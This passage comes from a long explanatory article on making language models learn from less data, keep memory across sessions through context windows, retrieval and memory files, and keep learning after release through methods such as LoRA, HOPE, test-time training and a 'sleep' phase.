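He also proposes a fairer comparison than the usual one between a teenager and a self-driving car. A general learning program would first spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then get 30 hours of driving. He argues that nobody can do this today, because otherwise companies would have done it instead of collecting so much driving data. Others think that a much larger version of EfficientZero might learn to drive from about two years of varied driving experience, but that it would be too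 big for a car's computer. No one has run either experiment.

It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to LLMs. An LLM learning to program by reinforcement learning can run its code, which takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting the result with a learned simulator. A simulator would be more useful for slow or expensive tasks, such as running a laboratory or negotiating a contract. But no one has demonstrated a world model broad enough for the range of work that LLMs do.

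### A company built on the gap

Flapping Airplanes, a start-up, is trying to make much larger gains. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) describes it as an 11-person laboratory that was two months old when it raised the money. It was postponing the search for customers and revenue to concentrate on research. Its founders are the brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, who came from Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants.

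The founders of one Sequoia-backed lab aim to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient, according to TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is the floor, not the ceiling*. The title refers to their belief that machines can eventually do better than the brain. They argue that data-efficient models would be commercially useful because many valuable fields, including robotics and scientific research, have little data. One founder told TechCrunch that a model a million times more data-efficient would be "probably a million times easier to put into the economy".

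A thousandfold gain would be about 80 times the best result in the Slowrun contest, and it would close most of the gap between LLMs and people. So far, the funding is evidence that investors take the goal seriously, but not that anyone knows how to reach it. *Better Wings*, in which the investor GV explains its decision, says the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster" but gives no technical details. If a very different design succeeded, it would still be unclear whether LLMs could do the same.

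A commenter on Patel's website, Dwarkesh, questioned whether training models to learn from less data is worth pursuing. The commenter accepted that the brain proves such learning is possible, but thought it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods to achieve, and would rather build on what LLMs already do well. This is a reasonable argument for spending most of the money on LLMs' existing strengths, but it doesn't show that a small laboratory shouldn't try something else.

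### Adding up the gains

The table lists the measured gains for text. The first row compares repetition with a single pass. The gains from weight decay and ensembles in the next two rows are in addition to the gain from repetition, but the 12.9-fold gain from the Slowrun work already includes all three.

| Method | Worth how much more text | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | nearly 4 times | same as for 4 times as much new text |
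| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.1 times | more, for a larger model |
| Ensemble of five models | 3.75 times | more, for training and use |
| Best Slowrun result | 12.9 times | at least 74 times more training |
| Hidden tokens | 1.3 times | about double per training step |
| Synthetic documents | roughly 3 to 3.5 times | more, to write the documents |
| Cellular automata | 1.3 to 1.6 times | less |

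Suppose that the best Slowrun result, hidden tokens, synthetic documents and cellular automata all worked independently of one another. Their gains would then multiply:

$$12.9 \times 1.3 \times 3.5 \times 1.6 \approx 94.$$

This total is almost certainly too high. Several of the methods work by preventing memorisation or by training on another model's output, so using one leaves less for the next to improve. The researchers also measured them against different baselines, and developers of frontier models already use some of them. Together, the methods would probably reduce the data needed by a factor of between 10 and 100, whereas LLMs train on at least 10,000 times as much language as a person hears and reads.

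The extra knowledge in frontier training sets doesn't explain all of this shortfall, because the Slowrun models were much less capable than a young teenager who has encountered about as much language. Even with hundreds of times the usual compute, the known methods don't make LLMs as data-efficient as humans.

The gains might not be the same for frontier models. The Stanford team's scaling laws predict that its data savings would stay roughly constant as the amount of text grows, but the team tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which could make these methods more valuable for frontier models.

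Most of the methods save data by using more compute. That can be sensible because compute is growing much faster than text. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a 74-fold increase in training would take about three years. The models could also cost more to run. Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be larger than today's and no cheaper to use, and he cites the size of the human brain as a precedent.

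But the compute needed to save a given amount of data is also falling. In February 2026, an ensemble of eight models in the Q Labs contest took 6 hours and 44 minutes to reach a loss of 3.264. By late April, entrants in the one-hour track had reached 3.195 on the same text with the same number of chips, mostly by making many small changes to the network and its training.

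## Giving models a lasting memory

When a session ended, even a model that had learned from as little text as a child does would lose most of what the user had told it. Persistent memory is a separate problem, and most of the solutions in use don't change the model's weights.

A person's memories are changes in the brain itself, whereas a deployed LLM's weights are fixed. New information is held only in its context window or in notes and databases kept by the surrounding software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the harness. The harness selects the text the model receives each time it runs. If a chatbot mentions something from last week, the harness has put a record of it back into the context window.

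### Following one fact

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that invoices now go to Marta, because Paul has left the accounts department. In May she asks the assistant to send an invoice. A human assistant would probably remember the change without looking it up, though people also forget such things or mix up names. An LLM could get the fact in four ways.

The simplest way for a model to recall the March message is to still have it in the context window, where the attention layers can access it directly. This fails if the session has ended or the window has overflowed. It can also fail while the message is still there, because accuracy tends to drop as the window fills.

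How far it drops depends on the task. One OpenAI test hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.5% to 73.8%. Other tests, such as GraphWalks, require the model to combine many pieces of text. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of links between points and asks which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this test at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The best models can therefore almost always find Marta's name in a long window, but they are less reliable at working out something that depends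 on hundreds of scattered messages.

The second way is for the model to summarize the conversation when the window fills up and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. The summary might include that the user "updated the invoicing process" but leave out Marta. Repeated compaction makes this worse. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail's chance of surviving ten summaries would be only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can lose details such as why an attempted repair failed. In its programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over between windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

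The third way is retrieval, which means searching old text. The harness cuts past conversations into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It does the same with the new request, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the window. The search may return an old message about sending invoices to Paul, which resembles the request just as closely. If the user writes only "send this to accounts", the search may find nothing useful.

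Finally, the model can keep a memory file. In March it writes "Invoices go to Marta", and the harness loads this note in later sessions. The model has to predict in March that the remark will matter in May, and it has to remove the older note about Paul without deleting notes that are still true.

### Where memory fails in practice

In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately. They generated about 3,000 histories, each with around 17 sessions between a user and an assistant. Nine reviewers checked what a good assistant should have recorded and deleted after each session. The researchers then asked 20 models roughly 20 questions per history. In one setting, the model received exactly the notes it needed, while in the other it had to build its own memory from the conversations and search that memory for the answer.

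| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi-K3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected notes that it wrote | 13% | 19% | 24% |
| Score for deleting the right notes, out of 100 | 30 | 41 | 29 |
| Share of the needed notes that it found in a correct memory | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| Correct answers when given the right notes | 96.3% | 95.0% | 85.2% |
| Correct answers from its own memory | 70.4% | 74.9% | 42.4% |
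| Refusals to answer from its own memory | 12% | 9% | 42% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26 percentage points lower when it had to manage its own memory. It could use the right notes almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in writing, maintaining and finding them. The models scored low on deletion even though the researchers gave them a correct set of earlier notes for that test.

The share of facts found in the models' notes probably understates what they kept. GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have answered 70% of the questions from 13% of the facts unless most of the questions were about facts it had saved, or it had worded other facts in ways the matching program missed. The models also had a second chance to add notes when they updated their memory. Some answers were lucky, since about 9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers had no support in the notes it had retrieved.

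Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best notes but scored low, partly because it often declined to answer. Some users would prefer that to a confident wrong answer. When it did answer from its own memory, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82% for Kimi-K3.

Half of what Tao and colleagues wanted models to remember was about how to work with a particular user, such as procedures the user and model had agreed on or corrections the user had made. Patel's complaint that a model loses what it has learned about his style between sessions is about this kind of memory. All 20 models did better with this kind of memory, combined with facts about the user, than with general lessons from experience.

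### Benchmarks that are nearly solved

Scores on older tests look much better. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that answered 95.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two widely used tests of memory for long conversations. On LongMemEval, its closest competitor, Mastra, scored 94.9%, and the older system Zep scored 71.2%. Agent Zero Memory's LongMemEval scores varied by only 3.4 points across eight different LLMs, so its developers credit the memory software for the result.

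The DyadMem scores vary far more, from 23% to 75%, because there each model does the recording and searching itself. Well-designed software can take over much of that work, at least for the kinds of questions its developers anticipated.

LongMemEval is also now a weak test of lasting memory. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), its histories are about 115,000 tokens long, so a current model could fit eight or nine of them into its million-token window and would hardly need a separate memory. A newer test called BEAM extends conversations to 10 million tokens, which is too long for that window. *When Does Memory Help?* also points out that these tests only check whether a model can answer questions, and proposes one in which the model has to act. For example, an assistant might correctly say that Marta handles invoices and still send the next one to Paul.

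### Three weeks in a window

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in 32,000 words in a 16-hour day. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so a million-token window holds

$$\frac{750{,}000}{32{,}000} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

of a person's language, or a little over three weeks. That is roughly the limit of today's leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Nobody could repeat three weeks of conversation word for word, so a window is much more exact than human memory, as well as much shorter. A window of a billion tokens would hold about 64 years of language.

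Making the window that long would be extremely expensive with ordinary attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. For $n$ tokens, that is about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Going from a million tokens to a billion therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by

$$\left(\frac{10^9}{10^6}\right)^2 = 10^6.$$

The rest of the network's work grows only a thousandfold, but at this length attention would dwarf it.

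Storage is a problem too. The computer keeps intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, these results take about 330 kilobytes per token at ordinary precision. For one user, a million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes of fast memory, and a billion about 330 terabytes.

Caching makes rereading much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Rereading a full million-token window at each of an agent's 200 steps would cost about $40. At the same rates, a billion tokens would cost $8,000 to read once and $200 to reread at each later step, even if the provider charged nothing for the extra comparisons.

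### Cheaper designs

Several designs avoid some or all of the quadratic growth in computation. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Information from further back can reach the current token only through intermediate tokens and layers, and much of it gets lost.

Sparse attention lets a token attend to any part of the text, but only to a few places. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model from 2025, uses a small scoring network to rank the earlier tokens, then applies full attention to the top 2,048. The scoring network still scores every earlier token, so computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

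A more radical solution is to stop keeping the earlier tokens. In state-space models such as Mamba, the network keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. A text a thousand times longer takes only a thousand times as much calculation and no more memory. But a state that holds $S$ bits can't preserve an arbitrary text with more than $S$ bits of information. The network has to select what to keep before it receives a question, which is the same difficulty that makes a memory file fail. Many developers therefore combine fixed-size states with full attention. Kimi Linear, for instance, uses three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer of full attention. This cuts the cache by up to three quarters, but calculation in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length.

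Retrieval avoids the problem differently, by leaving most of the text outside the model. A search index can cover a billion tokens with little compute, and the model reads only the passages the search returns. This works well for the question of who handles invoices, but less well for one like "How has my writing changed over the past ten years?", because no small set of passages contains the answer.

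### Memory in current products

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved facts that users explicitly asked it to remember, according to IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026). A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful information from past chats without being told to. In June 2026 OpenAI made a new version of dreaming the basis of the whole system and cut the computing power it needs to about a fifth. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that the new version can also update memories as time passes, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip into one about a past trip.

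As its name suggests, the process resembles a sleeping brain in going back over the day's experience. But the result is still text that the harness gives to the model, and ChatGPT's weights stay the same. This helps users because, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT记忆大升级，十亿人免费用* (2026), they can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them and correct it, which nobody can do with another person's memory.

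A product may also give users less memory than its model could support. Google advertises a context window of up to a million tokens for paying users of its Gemini app, but Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, describes complaints that chats lose earlier messages well before that limit. These are a few users' reports, not measurements. If they are right, some of the forgetting people notice in chatbots comes from how companies run the models, probably to save money, and is weak evidence of what LLMs can do.

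### How much brains and models store

LLMs already hold more facts than any person, so they don't forget last week's conversation for lack of space. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. At two bits, a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's guess for the largest, could hold

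$$5\times10^{12} \times 2 = 10^{13}\ \text{bits},$$

or 1.25 terabytes.

The best-known estimate for people is much smaller. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments, including some on reading and recognising pictures, to work out that people add only one or two bits a second to their long-term memory. Allowing for forgetting, he estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. On that estimate, the large model could hold 10,000 times as much as a person, and even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could hold 16 times as much.

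The brain's physical capacity is far greater than Landauer's estimate of what people retain. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that synapses in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits each. If human synapses are similar, 100 trillion of them could hold $4.7\times10^{14}$ bits, nearly 50 times as much as the model and 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

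These figures measure different things, so the second ratio doesn't mean the brain wastes almost all of its capacity. Landauer counted what people could show they remembered in a test, which leaves out most of what goes into walking, seeing or speaking. But the figures suggest that people's advantage in memory doesn't come from remembering more facts. Some of their forgetting may result from learning all the time. People tend to study one topic after another and can overwrite what they don't revisit, while pretraining mixes all its material together, which protects old knowledge.

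Models are also slow to memorise. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of research on LLM memory, cite experiments in which the number of facts a model stored, $C$, followed the formula

$$C = C^{*} - \alpha e^{-\beta E},$$

where $E$ is the number of passes over the training data, $C^{*}$ is the most the model could ever hold, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Each extra pass adds less than the one before. The ceiling $C^{*}$ rises in proportion to the model's size, and the experimenters concluded that a model could hardly memorise every public fact in ordinary pretraining. A person can learn Marta's new role from hearing it once. Storing it reliably in the weights by ordinary pretraining would take many repetitions, which is one reason why developers use notes.

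Notes take up little space. The 750 million words in 64 years of a person's language would fill about 4.5 gigabytes as plain text, less than many phones have free, so a harness could keep everything. The DyadMem results show that the difficulty is retrieving the right part at the right time.

### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the harshest published rating of LLM memory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored 0% for long-term memory storage.

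That ability has three parts. Associative memory, worth 4 points, includes applying a user's corrections unprompted in later sessions. For example, a user might ask the model to format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Memory for meaningful material, such as the plot of a film the model saw last weekend, and verbatim memory, such as recalling a shopping list, are worth 3 points each.

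A chatbot with a memory file could do some of these things in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. They argue that relying on long windows is inefficient and breaks down on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also argue that retrieval fetches facts from a database but doesn't give a model the integrated memory of its own experience that it would need for real learning.

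The zero therefore depends partly on what one chooses to count. It fairly describes a bare model with fixed weights but is less useful for describing a product, since a model that answers 70% of questions from a memory it built itself clearly has some long-term memory in the everyday sense. The shopping list and the balance sheet are also tests of behaviour, and where the system stored the list doesn't matter to a user who gets the right one back.

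A new rating would help show how much the products have improved, but in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed ratings for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Whether a notebook is enough

On one view, a model with good notes has all the memory it needs. It can read hundreds of pages very quickly, so consulting notes slows it down much less than it would a person. Some experiments show that saved text can improve performance as well as recall. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck as they go. Keeping files between attempts improved its results three times as much as it improved those of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Better models seem to take better notes or use them better, but Anthropic reported only this ratio, so the gain itself could be small.

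The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness. With an OpenAI harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the same weights scored 99.9%. The second run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, because the model could reuse its earlier work. This memory lasts within a task and not over months, but the result shows that a model tested with a poor harness can score far below its ability.

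The education researcher Stephen Downes takes the opposite view in *What is agent memory?* (2026). He argues that in people "the model is the memory": the brain has no separate store that it writes to and reads from, and only sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks work that way. He is right that human memories are changes in the network that does the thinking. But the brain isn't a single uniform store either. The hippocampus records new events quickly and helps to bring them back, and Jia and colleagues compare retrieval systems to it. People also do much of their best work with sticky notes and textbooks, so a memory isn't inferior just because it is outside the model.

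Downes's stronger point is that storing text isn't the same as learning from it. A student who has copied out a textbook has the information but may not be able to solve the problems at the back. In the chess lesson, Llama 3.1 could use a finished ranking but hadn't made one itself. Stored notes help most when somebody has already organised them, and the DyadMem results suggest that models are still fairly bad at organising them.

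In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that using a long context window to imitate memory won't work over weeks or months, and that models need a dedicated solution, perhaps lasting changes to their weights. Although Khoja helped give GPT-5 its score of zero for long-term memory, he and Hiscott expect the solution to take a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, and probably not a new paradigm on the scale of the transformer.

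How much a model's notes leave out depends on the job. Looking after a client's accounts mostly requires knowing facts, rules and exceptions, which a model can write down. An editor's feel for one author's prose is harder to put into words. A note such as "prefers short sentences" contains much less information than the fifty corrections it came from, although a model with a large enough context window could reread all fifty before it starts.

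## Training models that keep learning after release

Changing a model's weights might capture what notes leave out, because the weights already hold skills that nobody could write down as rules. But they also hold everything else the model learned in training, so updating them on one author's corrections can damage unrelated skills. The many methods for limiting this damage differ in which weights they change, when they change them, and whether the changes last beyond the session.

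### Two lessons and a shared weight

Catastrophic forgetting can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model predicts how many days late a parcel will arrive:

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 for a large parcel and 0 for a small one, while $x_2$ is 1 for a foreign parcel and 0 for a domestic one. In reality, foreign parcels arrive two days late and size makes no difference. Both weights start at zero, and each example changes them by

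$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_i,$$

where $y$ is the actual delay and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weight therefore changes only when its feature is present.

The first lesson contains only large foreign parcels, so training can't separate the effect of size on the delay from the effect of origin, and it raises both weights to 1. The second lesson contains only large domestic parcels, which arrive on time. Training lowers the weight for size to 0, and the model now predicts that large foreign parcels will be only one day late.

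| Stage | Weight for size | Weight for origin | Prediction, large foreign (correct: 2) | Prediction, large domestic (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lesson 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After lesson 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lesson 1 again | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lesson 2 again | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After many more rounds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The model could have learned both lessons, since weights of 0 and 2 give the right answer every time. It forgot the first lesson because nothing in the second pushed the weight for origin up. When the lessons alternate, the remaining error halves each round. An LLM has the same problem, but with billions of weights, many of which contribute to more than one skill.

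Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the parcel model's second lesson adds a penalty equal to the square of each weight's distance from 1, the weight for size settles at 0.5 and both predictions are half a day off. The model forgets less but learns the new lesson less well. A penalty on changes to the sum of the two weights would have avoided both errors here, but tracking how billions of weights depend on one another takes far too much memory and computation.

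### How brains limit forgetting

Brains seem to avoid much of this by learning with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the cortex changes gradually (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen writes that this should help because, once the hippocampus has stored a memory, the cortex can learn it slowly, mixed with other experiences. The parcel model learned both of its lessons in the same way, by alternating between them.

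According to *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), when the sleeping brain replays the day's experiences, it extracts general patterns and connects them with knowledge already stored in the cortex. During deep sleep it also weakens synapses overall, which offsets daytime strengthening and keeps the network from becoming saturated. The role of dreaming sleep is less certain, but this stage may strengthen some new connections and let the brain try out possible future situations.

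People with anterograde amnesia keep their old memories and can follow what is happening now, but their new experiences don't become lasting memories. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs to these patients, because nothing moves from the context window into their weights.

The dendrite simulation that The Transmitter reported in October 2026 suggests another protection against forgetting, inside single neurons. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes simulated neurons with several branches each. Inhibitory signals that depended on the context determined which branches could change, while the others kept their connections. One neuron could therefore belong to several memories through different branches. For the parcel model, this would be like having separate weights for the sizes of foreign and domestic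 parcels.

The simulated network could recall a whole memory from part of it. It also learned to use sounds to tell apart images that looked the same. However, the protection works only if the right inhibition arrives in each context, so some other part of the brain has to recognise that the context has changed. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports imaging evidence from the hippocampus that dendrites can act independently of the rest of the neuron. The proposed mechanism depends on this independence, but the finding doesn't show that inhibition protects memories as the simulation assumes.

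Learning all the time may also reduce how much people can remember. Changing a synapse to record a new memory can erase what it already holds, so a synapse that has to protect an old memory can't record a new one. Instituto de Neurociencias de Alicante's *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (2026) describes a related trade-off. Reducing inhibition in one part of the hippocampus made it easier to tell similar experiences apart, but made memories more vulnerable to interference as the amount to remember grew. LLMs that learned continually might face a similar trade-off, and would then have to keep growing or give up some of their large advantage over people in stored facts.

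### Retraining and added weights

The standard remedy for forgetting is to keep training a model on the old task while it learns the new one. The University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) compares this to a student who takes refresher lessons in French while learning Spanish. An LLM developer mixes new text with a sample of the old, trains all the weights on the mixture, and releases the result as an update.

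Developers can update an existing model by continuing to train it on new material mixed with only some of the old data. A reader of Transformer pointed this out in response to its claim that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Continued training takes far less computation. When Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues adapted existing Llama 3 models for their experiments, they continued pretraining with 15 billion tokens, which takes about a thousandth of the computation of the original training on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

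Practising old tasks doesn't prevent all forgetting. Researchers have found that a network's performance on the old task still drops when it starts the new one, then recovers, which they call the stability gap. The same thing happens in the parcel model. When it starts training on both kinds of parcel after the first lesson, its foreign predictions are still correct, so the first update corrects only the domestic error. That lowers the weight for size and makes the foreign predictions wrong until the weight for origin adjusts to compensate. This hardly matters if the developer releases only the finished model, but a model that served users while it was learning could temporarily get worse at things it used to do well.

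Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, LoRA changes the output to

$$Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ turns the input into a short list of $r$ numbers and $B$ expands that list to full length again. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. With $r=16$, $A$ and $B$ together have only 131,072. Adding them to all the main matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each. A company could store such an adapter for each of a million users in 84 terabytes, while a million full copies of the model would take 16 petabytes.

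Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while attached, the adapter can disrupt old skills. Training one adapter on a series of tasks can also make it forget earlier ones. A developer can keep a separate adapter for each task, but other software then has to choose between them, and what one adapter learns doesn't automatically help the next. LoRA also has limited room for large changes. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

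### Weights that change as the model reads

Some newer designs change weights while the model is in use. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. As text comes in, the memory network learns to produce a stored value $v_t$ when it receives a matching key $k_t$. Leaving out some refinements, its weights $M$ change by

$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2.$$

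A large error means something surprising has happened, and it causes a large change to the memory. The factor $\alpha_t$ makes old content fade. The memory takes up the same space however long the text is, so it needs far fewer computing resources than a very long context window.

Nested Learning, a framework from the same research group, extends this to a range of speeds. In a standard transformer, the context changes with every token, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, don't change after training. HOPE, a model based on Nested Learning, replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that change at different intervals. For example, the first block might change every 1,000 tokens and the second every 10,000. If new material overwrites something in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and training can pass it back to the fast one. Most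 blocks aren't due for an update at any given moment, which limits the computation needed.

The versions of HOPE that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch were small, with 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For the main tests of continual learning, they converted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters into HOPE models. In one test, the models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories that arrived in stages. HOPE was the most accurate on this test and two similar ones. It beat elastic weight consolidation and a Llama model that had the same extra training but could learn only in its context window.

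Another experiment tested something closer to learning a skill. The models had to use material in the context to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining data. The ordinary Llama model did well with either language alone, but when it was given one after the other, it did little better than it had without the material. When HOPE with three extra levels of memory was given both languages in sequence, it nearly matched the ordinary model's results on one language at a time.

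HOPE recalls details less well than a standard transformer when it uses a compressed memory in place of full attention. In a test of finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, HOPE succeeded 78% of the time and the transformer 94%. When they had to choose between several similar items, HOPE scored 15% and the transformer 61%. A second version of HOPE that kept full attention scored about the same as the transformer on both tests, so the new memory blocks work best as an addition to a context window.

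Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, kept a standard design and continued ordinary training while the model read. Their model can look back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of its weights to predict those tokens better:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

where $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $\ell_t$ is the prediction error on token $t$. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 updates. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each of these has a fixed partner layer that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

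Training a normal model on text as it reads doesn't work well. In a small demonstration using a model without attention, it was only slightly better than not training at all. Tandon and colleagues got much better results by preparing the model to learn this way. During the original training, the model updated its weights as it read each text, and they adjusted its starting weights to reduce the errors it made along the way. In the demonstration, a model prepared like this did almost as well as one with full attention. The preparation in effect gave the model a prior that makes later learning faster, as evolution may have done for people.

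At 3 billion parameters, the prepared model predicted long texts slightly better than a transformer with full attention. It kept this advantage as the texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it was 2.7 times faster. But Tandon and colleagues designed it to compress what it reads rather than recall every detail. It also starts each new text from the same weights, so as tested it learns within a document but doesn't accumulate knowledge over months.

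### Moving experience into the weights

A model can keep what it learned from a conversation if training moves the effect of the conversation into its weights. Context distillation does this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the conversation $c$ in its window and the student doesn't. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid c,x)\big),$$

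which measures how far its answers $y$ to a question $x$ differ from the teacher's. If this works, the model behaves as though it still had the conversation in front of it. Researchers can repeat the cycle, as Ye and colleagues did in *Online Experiential Learning* (2026): the model works on tasks, extracts useful lessons from its attempts, distils them into its weights and then works on more tasks.

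This can also do harm. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that when the teacher has very informative context, such as a worked solution, the student can stop expressing uncertainty while it reasons. The student improved on familiar mathematics problems, but its scores on unfamiliar ones fell by as much as 40%.

Distillation takes a training run for each new piece of experience. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, avoids this by using a second network that reads a document and outputs adapter weights for the LLM. This network is trained in advance to approximate the weights that ordinary training would have produced. Training it takes the most compute, but developers do this only once. The model that Fan and colleagues tested edited its weights without a second network, but its gains did not accumulate.

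SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes conclusions that follow from it, and a copy of the model then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the texts that improve the copy's answers. This takes many small training runs because testing each text requires training a copy on it.

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced a method that adds a sleep phase to a model's life. OpenAI's "dreaming" only writes notes for ChatGPT, whereas this process changes the weights. The version in *Language Models Need Sleep* builds on HOPE's blocks and runs just before a fast block is due to change:

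1. The model calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the update answers as the model did before it. The old version grades each token the new version writes, and reinforcement learning rewards the new version for continuing the old one's texts in a similar way.
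4. It applies the update and clears the small added weights that had built up in the fast block, which frees them for new experience.

In the next stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about the new material. Randomly chosen, unrelated parts of the network also contribute, which is meant to produce unexpected connections. The model selects the texts most likely to change it, trains a copy of itself on each, and learns to write more of the kind that helped.

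In one test, models answered questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see. Their scores are the percentages of questions they answered correctly.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

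The models learned almost nothing from ordinary training on the raw text, but training on texts they had written about it helped a great deal. Most of the gain therefore comes from an idea that SEAL already used, and the full method adds another two or three percentage points. The 200-passage test provides little evidence about forgetting because the models studied all the passages in one training run rather than one after another.

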